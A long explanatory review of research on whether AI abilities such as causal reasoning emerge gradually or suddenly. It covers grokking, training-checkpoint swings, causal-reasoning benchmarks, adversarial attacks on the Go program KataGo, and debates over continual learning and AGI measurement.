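A single value of k barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by eight scores about 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components for these five values, the network's performance fell to chance. When they removed the other components instead, it improved slightly.

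They then measured how well the network did at different points in training with only the five components, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the visible jump. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks large weights, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only during this last stage, when the general method was already in place.

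So a general mechanism can form gradually inside a network whose behaviour changes suddenly. In principle, that gives people time to notice it before the behaviour changes. However, Nanda and colleagues could build their measures only because they had already worked out the method the trained network used, so nobody could have used those measures to predict the change the first time it happened.

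Frontier models train under very different conditions from the small network that grokked, so general reasoning may not emerge the same way. The small network learned one task with exact answers from the same few thousand examples, repeated many times, and it didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. A large language model trains on most of its text about once and learns an enormous number of tasks together. Even on clock arithmetic, the delay doesn't always appear. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of network sizes that grok consistently narrows as the clock gets larger. With 193, 197 or 199 hours, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

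*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find grokking in a realistic model. The study used ten checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model made of many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process each piece of text. The model memorised different groups of text at different times, and its results on related test questions improved later, after a longer delay for harder material, so there was no single moment when everything improved. The routes that different texts took through the experts also became more similar, even after the model had stopped getting better at predicting those texts.

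Some of the sharpness comes from the method. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so each group's score had to rise at about that point. They also gave each checkpoint some extra training before testing it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) objects to this kind of test because the extra training makes it unclear whether the original training caused the change. The difference in timing between groups is still informative, and it looks more like gradual change than a single jump.

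### Abilities that come and go

A model can lose an ability during training and then regain it, although most of this research treats abilities as permanent once gained. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models a few sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, and then asking for 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 81% of such questions right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments). At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7% right.

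The model's ordinary benchmark scores and loss were stable throughout. The swings persisted when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, so strict scoring doesn't explain them. They also weren't momentary noise, since one more training step barely changed the results.

Wen and colleagues hypothesize that general and shallow methods compete for space in the network, and that recent training text determines which one the model uses. They chose prompts that encourage the shallow answer, but the model evidently could still subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens and didn't use that ability. This is similar to Ruthenis's expectation that older habits will often override a general mechanism.

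A checkpoint that generalised well on one dataset often did badly on another. This suggests that several mechanisms were involved, since a single general mechanism should switch on and off for many tasks together. Results on different datasets were more closely related in larger models, so the mechanisms may become more unified as models grow.

The choice of checkpoint still affected performance after further training. The researchers gave the same mathematical training to a checkpoint saved at 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on their tests, and to one saved at 4.9 trillion, which hadn't. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

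### The overall trend

Progress continued after GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also arrived in 2024. In a later Epoch analysis with data to September 2026, the rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year, close to the 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

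The best score began rising faster in April 2024, but it didn't jump. If the old rate had continued, the best score in September 2026 would be about 17 points lower, a gap equal to roughly two years of progress at the old rate. That gap built up over many models, none far above its predecessor, so there was no large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

An index like this would probably miss a jump in one ability. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a model that went from 0% to 100% on one of them would gain only 2.5 points. Epoch's method is more complicated, but one test still can't move the total much. The index also covers only abilities that someone has thought to test, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero can't show which model is closest to succeeding.

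Most importantly, the index would rise in all three cases. Developers can improve scores by training models on more kinds of problem, whether or not the models get better at unfamiliar ones. So the steady rise is weak evidence about general causal reasoning. Measuring that requires tests with problems meant to be unfamiliar, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles.

### Which jumps can people foresee?

Jumps caused by strict scoring are the easiest to predict. If a model gets 95% of steps right and its error rate halves every year, its success rate on 50-step tasks should rise from 8% to 28% after one year and 53% after two. A forecaster needs only a measure that gives partial credit and some reason to think the trend in that measure will continue.

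Real changes of mechanism are harder to predict, but researchers have had some success in small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it this time. A model first needs an attention head that attends to the previous word. In 30 small models with identical settings, when this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction. The head typically formed about 15% of the training run before induction appeared.

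Howe also tested for false alarms, using models whose data or design he had altered so that they could not learn induction. In an artificial language where looking at the previous word was useful in itself, the simple alarm went off in all ten of these models. A stricter rule, based on more of the known mechanism, gave no false alarms.

Other warning signs can be used with less knowledge of the mechanism. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that in all 54 cases where a network learned a hard task, a general measure of its internal activity changed beforehand. But because the network learned the task in every case, these results don't show how often the same change occurs when no new ability follows. Snell and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that training a smaller model directly on a task can bring out an ability that otherwise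 appears only in larger models. Developers could use this to anticipate an ability in larger models, provided they already know which one to look for.

Some of the suddenness therefore comes from how abilities are scored, and some from real, rapid changes inside the network. So far, researchers have found these internal changes only in small skills such as copying and clock arithmetic. The best warning methods depend on knowing which parts a skill needs. Nobody has such a list for general causal reasoning, so if it arrived in one abrupt change, today's methods might give no recognisable warning.

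## How well do language models reason about cause and effect?

Researchers can test causal reasoning without examining a language model's internals, by asking it questions about causes and grading the answers. A model that scores well may be repeating causal facts from its training text, such as that smoking causes cancer. Or it may be working out the answers from causal structure, in which case it should do equally well on systems that nobody has written about.

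Language models can answer some causal questions by recall alone. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that explains a rise in academic performance by "increased access to educational resources", an explanation it could have learned from many articles.

Other questions supply the numbers and ask for a calculation. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, quote one that runs roughly as follows:

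- Of the patients not assigned a drug treatment, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister.
- Of the patients assigned the treatment, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister.
- Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol?

A program generated this question, which is absurd but does have an answer. Suppose the assignment is random and affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister. Dividing the change in cholesterol by the change in sisters gives the effect of a sister:

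(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

In the numbers given, having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. But a model would also answer no if it ignored the numbers and relied only on the fact that having a sister is unrelated to cholesterol.

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, has about 10,000 yes/no questions covering Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning (association, intervention and counterfactuals). GPT-4 scored 62% on it and LLaMA-1, a smaller model, scored 44%, while guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 may have scored higher because larger models reason better, or because they have learned more facts about topics such as smoking. In Yu and Zhou's tests, the best of nine large open models answered 71% of CLadder's intervention questions correctly.

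### Questions from recent news

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to ask a model about things it can't have read. Chi and colleagues tested four models using articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between January and April 2024, after the models' training data ended. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a background passage. In the hard version, the wrong options include false causal claims that GPT-3.5 Turbo made up about the same article.

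| Test | Source of the text | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 99% | 75% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 86% | 68% |
| CausalNet | Recent, written by ChatGPT | 93% | 67% |
| News questions, easy | 2024 | 76% | 62% |
| News questions, hard | 2024 | 69% | 57% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and can't derive new knowledge as people do. But scores don't consistently fall as the text gets newer. Three of the four models, including Claude, did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. The news questions also differ from the older ones in how misleading their wrong options are, and any mistakes GPT-3.5 Turbo made in the answer key would lower every model's score. So the drop could come from unfamiliar material, harder questions or a worse answer key.

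They also make the theoretical argument that LLMs predict each word from the words before it, but a sentence can mention an effect before its cause, so word order is a poor guide to causal order. This is true, but people also read one word after another and usually work out which event caused which.

### Replacing the familiar words

Yu and Zhou replaced the names in the questions with symbols, so "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, but left the numbers and causal structure unchanged. A model that computes the answer should do equally well on both versions. They tested five small open models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and nine with 70 billion or more.

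| Models and questions | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, CLadder interventions | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Large models, CLadder interventions | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Large models, CRASS (everyday counterfactuals) | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| Large models, e-CARE (everyday causes) | 81.1% | 63.0% |

With placeholders, the small models scored 7.6 points lower on CLadder's intervention questions. They lost the most on familiar subjects, dropping 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on smoking. On questions about water, though, they scored nearly 9 points higher with placeholders. You would expect this pattern if the models were partly answering from what they already knew.

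The much larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weaker evidence. Those questions contain no numbers or diagram, so replacing every noun, as Yu and Zhou did, can remove the information needed to answer them. For example, nobody can say what happens when X₁ falls on X₂ without knowing what X₁ is.

CLadder also has questions whose variables had meaningless names from the start. Replacing these names with placeholders made no difference on average, which Yu and Zhou take as confirmation that losing familiar words caused the original 7.6-point drop. But the small models already scored near chance on these questions, so their scores could hardly fall further. Two of the five gave the same answer to nearly every question. The result does suggest that these models had little ability to do the calculation without familiar words.

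Some of the 7.6 points may come from damaged grammar. The question "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?", while the data above it still described people who "drink coffee". Yu and Zhou think this was a minor factor.

The nine large models lost 6.7 points on average, so going from 14 billion parameters to roughly a trillion barely reduced the gap. However, the models had to answer without writing out any working, and few people could do the sister calculation that way either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points, though about a fifth of its responses contained no usable answer. The study also included no proprietary models. It is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't produce causal reasoning in quick answers, but weak evidence about what the leading models of 2026 can do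 when they reason before answering.

### Teaching the calculation

If present methods can't produce causal reasoning, training on causal problems should fail or help only on near copies of those problems. Two studies tested this prediction with the Qwen2.5 family of open models.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave models a complete causal description of a random system with ten yes/no variables and asked for a probability. The models had to use the causal structure but did not have to discover it. When the structure is given, questions about intervention are easier than questions about association. In the factory example, forcing the lamp on leaves the chance of heat unchanged, but seeing it lit changes that chance, so the model must first calculate the new one.

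Researchers trained some models by reinforcement learning. A model wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question, a program checked the answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Other models learned to give the correct answer directly. At 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning worked better on association and intervention questions. It also carried over better to levels of question that the model hadn't trained on. The models trained this way made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation, and they more often broke a long calculation into short steps.

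Reinforcement learning failed at 3 billion parameters. Before training, the model attempted calculations but was rarely right, and afterwards it mostly guessed instead. On counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning did no better than direct training at any model size. These questions require two linked copies of the system, one as it was and one with the change, with the same chance events in both. Lu and colleagues found no attempt to build these copies in the reasoning they read, and a hint about how to do it barely helped.

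This dependence on earlier success could turn gradual progress into something that looks like a threshold. If all 32 attempts fail, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce. Assuming that attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises quickly:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 97% |

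A model that improved from 0.1% to 5% would still score very poorly on an ordinary test, but it would be far easier to train.

Developers can also avoid the problem by starting with easier questions. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model of the kind that failed in Lu and colleagues' study. They had GPT-5 write small programs in which each variable depends on others, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Setting a variable to a chosen value and running the program shows the true effect. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model could not rely on remembered facts. It practised on programs with two variables, then four, six and eight, training at each stage on its own correct solutions. With the same number of questions, this worked better than training only on the eight-variable programs.

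Its accuracy on new programs rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to the 44.7% that GPT-5.5 scored without this training. These tasks involve definite values rather than the probabilities in Lu and colleagues' tasks, so the two studies don't conflict. Together they suggest that a model's failure to learn from hard causal problems may be due more to the order of its training problems than to the model's limits.

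An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable in the program, not just the one of interest. So GPT-5.5 may be much better at tracing single effects than its score suggests.

The training also helped on material that was new to the model. On programs about medicine, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, so about half of the gain carried over. It also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language. Training on programs helped more there than training on ordinary-language descriptions alone, and training on programs first and descriptions second worked best. Scores also rose on other researchers' problems, including versions of school mathematics questions.

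A leading model still seems to do better with familiar names. GPT-5.5 got 60.9% on the medical programs, 16 points more than on the programs with meaningless names, and three untrained Qwen models also did better on the medical ones. The medical programs weren't renamed copies of the others, so they may have been easier for some other reason. But the pattern agrees with Yu and Zhou's, and the only model that did better without familiar words was the one trained on meaningless names.

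### What prediction alone teaches

Both training studies gave the model the rules of the system, but scientists usually have only observations. The orbit-predicting network of Vafa and colleagues was also given only observations, and its implied laws of gravity made no sense. Their main test, which didn't depend on any formula, checked whether the network treated two planets in nearly the same state alike when adapted to a new task. A network should do so if it has learned that, under Newton's laws, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine a planet's next move, whatever its earlier path.

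The researchers therefore gave the network 100 small new tasks, each with answers that depended only on the state, and tested how it generalised from a few examples. It often gave different answers for planets in very similar states, and similar answers for planets in very different ones. Although it predicted orbits accurately, it didn't use a Newtonian description in the new tasks.

The board game Othello helps explain why. Networks trained to continue lists of moves chose a legal move about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to output the whole board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept the information that its original training rewarded, and that training had never required different answers for two boards with the same legal moves. Across several kinds of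 network, those that grouped boards more correctly also did better at new tasks, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

Liu and colleagues, who blame the arbitrary labels that stood for positions, found that the original network's map of space was too distorted to give the distances on which force depends (a linear readout recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86). They then measured how the map improves in a simpler, one-dimensional problem. With D the amount of training data and V the number of labels, the error in the map was

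1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data cuts the error by more than half, but doubling both the data and the number of labels leaves the error about 13% higher than before. In a larger version with 7,000 labels, adding data eventually brought little improvement, while cutting the labels to 128 helped greatly.

A few changes to the inputs and training were enough for such networks to learn mechanics, but someone who had tested the original design with more and more data might have concluded that they couldn't. A gap that looks persistent can therefore have a simple solution.

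### Results from 2026 models

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports results on CounterBench, a set of yes/no counterfactual questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3%, or 52.1% with a medium amount of reasoning. All three scores are consistent with guessing. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier that does not model causes, scored 79.1%.

These results probably tell us more about the questions than about the models. If a random forest can get 79%, superficial features of the text must predict the official answers. And when several generations of models improve at almost everything else but stay exactly at chance on one test, a likely explanation is that correct reasoning doesn't help a model match the official answers.

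Other tests do show differences between the models. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests agents on causal problems in data science, GPT-6 Astra led one set of tasks with a pass rate of 96.1%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. Astra's median error was less than half as large (0.084 against 0.223), and it passed in all three attempts on 94% of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. In another ranking, Astra came fourth, behind the open model GLM 5.3 but well ahead of GPT-5.5. These results show rapid improvement between generations in data science, a field where developers have strong reasons to train their models.

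Open-ended questions seem harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to trace the consequences of imagined changes to the world, and scored their answers for coherent causal structure and coverage. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine more of the outcome. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness with images. Models were fairly reliable at identifying causal relations already visible in an image, but less reliable at predicting what would follow if something changed.

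### Choosing what to change

In all of these tests, someone else decides what the model sees, but general causal reasoning in an unfamiliar situation also requires choosing what to try. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave models a hidden system in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. A model could observe the system, set variables to chosen values a limited number of times, and then submit a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The score rewards true arrows and penalises false ones.

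| Method | Score for arrows |
|---|---|
| PC (a classical algorithm) with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Random diagram | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4's causal diagrams were no better than random ones. The language models tended to draw too many arrows, whereas the PC algorithm drew few, most of them correct. Giving the models statistical tools often made them decline to answer instead of running more useful experiments.

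PC checks which correlations disappear when other variables are held fixed. It suits tidy simulated data like this, so scoring below it is not a serious failing. The high score for random diagrams also shows a weakness in the test, because the hidden systems had so many arrows that guesses often matched one. Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on the benchmark rather than an assessment of the models, and they plan to recalibrate the benchmark. Both models are also behind the current leaders.

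*CausalGame* (2026) tests agents' causal thinking in games. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 across 14 scores, and its predecessor Opus 4.5 averaged 67.6. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 58.4, practically the same as the much smaller GPT-5 mini (58.3). The margins of error run from about 4 to 11 points, so the test could miss a moderate improvement, but both measured gains are much smaller than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra in data science.

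*ACED-Bench* (2026) tests a more practical version of the problem, in which agents must diagnose and repair a system whose causal model is hidden. It also cites earlier work in which shuffling the feedback that LLM agents received barely affected their behaviour. If newer models behave the same way, better experiments won't help them much unless they also learn to revise their conclusions in response to the results.

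### Causal reasoning, or more familiar problems?

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems shrinks, but mostly when several conditions are met together. Larger models did little better on Yu and Zhou's placeholder questions when they had to answer immediately. In Lu and colleagues' study, accuracy rose with size much faster when models could reason first. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning, without further training, beat one of the same size trained to answer directly. Larger size and longer reasoning therefore seem to make each other more effective, at least when the problem is a calculation.

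What the trained models learned is less clear. Astorga and colleagues' model can't have been recalling facts about variables with meaningless names, and its gains on other researchers' problems suggest that it had learned something reusable about tracing a change through a system, which is a real part of causal reasoning. But half the gain disappeared on the medical programs, even though they came from the same GPT-5 procedure as the training programs, had the same range of sizes and included the same kinds of question. Astorga and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee that a model has learned rules that hold everywhere.

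Causal reasoning also requires finding a causal model as well as using one. Neither training study taught language models to find one, and they do worst on the tests that require it. This could be because discovery is a different kind of ability, or because developers have trained them on far more calculations than experiments. The success with simulators gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously, since a program that can check an answer about an intervention can also let a language model carry one out.

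Such training would help distinguish the gradual case from the persistent gap case only if the test systems differed in kind from the training ones. For example, a model could practise on systems without feedback loops and then investigate one where two variables affect each other. The model would be learning to investigate if practice on more kinds of system steadily improved its results on kinds it had never met. If it needed practice on every new kind, it would only be becoming familiar with more problems.

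## Can a system be superhuman in some fields and never become general?

The best-studied case of superhuman skill combined with a serious weakness is in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point that touches it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches through possible continuations. With enough search, it is far better than any human.

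Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network purely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

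The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

People can copy the method. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. According to *Beyond the Board*, a later summary of this research, amateurs can win this way too. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so years of excellent results against ordinary opponents had not revealed it.

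### What KataGo failed to learn

People judge a ring like any other group, by counting the empty points around it. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained that the program fails to do this because rings are rare when it plays itself, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Ring positions also differ in a huge number of ways, such as the size of the ring, whether the stones inside it are safe, and how many empty points each side has left. Learning to handle one kind therefore doesn't help with most of the others.

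*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness, more directly about cause and effect. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The paper's "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones where this rule stops it from recapturing. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, so it has the information it needs. But when Wu changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The choice of rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and his best guess is that the network had overgeneralised from those. Someone with a causal model of the game would expect the rule change to alter the result in these positions.

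### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, which soon made the program almost immune to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and a stronger repair in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds.

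| Defence | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
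| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The defender from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games against attacks it had already faced, but the newly trained attacker beat it with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. To a human, the attacker's rings looked much like the earlier ones and were no harder to handle.

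Tseng and colleagues tested whether the fault lay in the design of the network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play instead, because it gives a program little incentive to explore positions that its own style of play never creates.

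Network design seems to matter somewhat, though. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer within one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But those games came from an existing attacker. Two other defences, practice on ring positions and the nine rounds of attack and defence, also held up well against the original attacker but failed against newly trained ones.

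The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin started with a two-stone advantage and won the deciding game by quietly building territory, but he said he couldn't be confident of doing it consistently. The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best humans is smaller than many experts had thought, but it isn't evidence about rings.

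The gap in KataGo's play has therefore persisted despite large gains in its average strength and several attempts to close it. It may not be permanent, though, because the repairs made attacks take more computing power, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could put attacks out of practical reach. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo can't read such advice, but a language model could at least receive it.

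### A chess engine that keeps improving

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks LLMs have a much more important gap. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning he expected LLMs to level off before they could radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a correction saying that he stands by the post but regrets the word "plateau".

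He compares LLMs to Stockfish, the chess program. Version 18 easily beats version 17, which easily beats version 16. Chess engines show no sign of levelling off, yet nobody worries that one will take over the world. The corrected claim is that LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that these weaknesses are important enough to stop LLMs from transforming the world.

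Byrnes concedes that "plateau" would be accurate in one sense. A chess engine that took a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia would never get above 50%:

score = ½ × chess + ½ × trivia

If the engine's chess score rose from 90% to 99%, its total would rise from 45% to 49.5%. On a test with nine chess puzzles for every trivia question, the same improvement would raise its total from 81% to 89%, which might make it look nearly finished. The average depends on the mix of questions the test's designers choose. So a rising average, like the one on Epoch's index, is compatible with Byrnes's view, and a slowdown wouldn't confirm it. Only results on whatever he thinks is missing bear on his view.

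Byrnes gives no argument for the view in the 2023 post. He says he prefers not to publish his reasons because, if they are right, they could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. That is a respectable motive, but it means readers can't check his reasons.

One commenter complained that "LLMs will plateau" conflates several claims. It could mean that a bigger version of the current system will never reach AGI, that no transformer trained on text will but one with another training objective would, or that no transformer will but a language model of some other design would. Much of the disagreement between the gradual and persistent gap cases depends on which claim people have in mind. If developers attach a new kind of memory to an LLM and it becomes general, people who expected gradual progress will call that ordinary progress, while those who expected a persistent gap will call the memory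 the missing method.

### Learning a new field without a teacher

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that copying people doesn't teach a system to learn as people do. He calls the point narrow and warns readers not to infer that LLMs are dumb or can't possibly scale to superintelligence.

The ability in question is continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after the main training has ended. People can do this in fields where nobody supplies lessons or correct answers. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to run a restaurant, who can start one, make mistakes and figure it out. When Byrnes asks people who expect LLMs to become AGI how an AI would do this, they tend to describe an engineering project, such as training the model on emails and files from many successful restaurants or building a simulated restaurant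 for it to practise in. Such projects can be slow and expensive, and they are impossible if the data doesn't exist.

A model can train on a great deal of human writing without picking up the human ability to learn. Suppose a network trains on the notebooks of thousands of chemistry students. It could learn to write like a beginner or like a graduate. But a real student's notes improve because years of study have changed the student's brain. To continue a notebook on a subject that nobody has studied before, the network would have to work out what those years would teach. Its weights would be fixed, so all the learning would have to happen in its temporary response to the text in front of it.

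Byrnes regards such in-context learning as weaker than learning that changes the weights. Some researchers conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian reasoning, which revises beliefs by the rules of probability and works for any subject. A reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* asked whether Byrnes considers in-context learning weaker because this approximation is poor, or because it starts out good but fails once the context window is full. If the context window is the problem, developers can keep enlarging it. If the approximation is poor, models should do badly even on short tasks in unfamiliar fields.

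Continual learning might be necessary for general causal reasoning, but KataGo shows that it isn't sufficient. KataGo learned Go without a teacher, and its weights kept changing for years, so within that one game it had the ability that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack. It still didn't learn to judge rings of stones. A system can therefore retain everything it learns and still learn the wrong thing, or need a vast number of examples for each lesson.

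### A zero among ten scores

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is an attempt to measure how uneven AI systems are. It defines AGI as a system at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and scores ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, goes through the results with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025).

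| Ability | How GPT-5 did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading, writing, mathematics | As good as most well-educated people, or better |
| Reasoning about new problems | Close to human level with text, worse with images |
| Vision | 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test (GPT-4o 43.8%, people 88.9%) |
| Working memory | At least human level for text; 59.7% on a test of spatial navigation (GPT-4o 38.8%), below the average person |
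| Recalling stored facts | Made up answers to more than 30% of a set of very specific questions |
| Speed | Faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, slower at some tasks with sound, images or computers |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero |

Hearing makes up the ten, and Khoja and Hiscott think it lags mainly because large AI companies haven't given it priority.

A system can have a high average score and still completely lack one ability. Suppose one system scores 90% on all ten abilities, and another scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth. Both average 90%. If a job needs all ten abilities and the chance of success is the product of the scores, the first system succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time, and the second never does. Real jobs aren't that strict, and people find ways around their own weaknesses. But if the missing ability is long-term memory, the 90% average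 would be very misleading for work that depends on remembering what happened last month.

Scores of zero are also hard to forecast from. GPT-4o and GPT-5 show a rough trend in spatial reasoning, but both scored zero on memory, so we can't tell from those scores whether the next model is close to succeeding.

But a score of zero can rise as soon as developers add a missing part. Much of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from support for images and sound. Khoja and Hiscott think long-term memory will need one breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, while ordinary engineering closes the other gaps. They count a score above 95% as reaching AGI, so a system with full marks on everything else would still need at least 50% on long-term memory.

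### Notes, long contexts and retraining

People who think present methods are enough reply that a system doesn't need human-style memory if it has good substitutes.

The simplest workaround is a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Khoja and Hiscott call this a "contortion" that works within a session but not over weeks or months. If a worker read and wrote 50,000 tokens a day, a million-token context would be full after 20 working days, and someone would have to decide what to delete.

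A model can also write notes for itself and read them later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's name or the reason for an old decision, but less well for skills such as riding a bicycle, which nobody can learn just by reading a book. Much office work, though, probably depends more on facts like these than on skills of that kind.

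Developers can also retrain the model, as they do for each new release. For example, they might collect successful sessions from a coding assistant and add them to the next month's training. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this could produce very powerful coding agents without being continual learning. The method needs successful sessions, so it should help most in fields where the model is already fairly good. If the model failed at every restaurant, developers would have no successful sessions from restaurants to train on.

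Changing the weights also risks damaging what the model already knows, and somebody has to turn messy experience into useful training examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) offers a way to address both problems. One copy of the model sees a task along with an expert's demonstration. A second copy sees only the task and makes its own attempt. Training then adjusts the second copy so that its predictions match those of the first. This turns what the model learned temporarily from text into a lasting change in its weights, which wasn't possible for Byrnes's frozen network. But the method needs an expert's demonstration, so it doesn't yet show a model mastering a field that has no experts.

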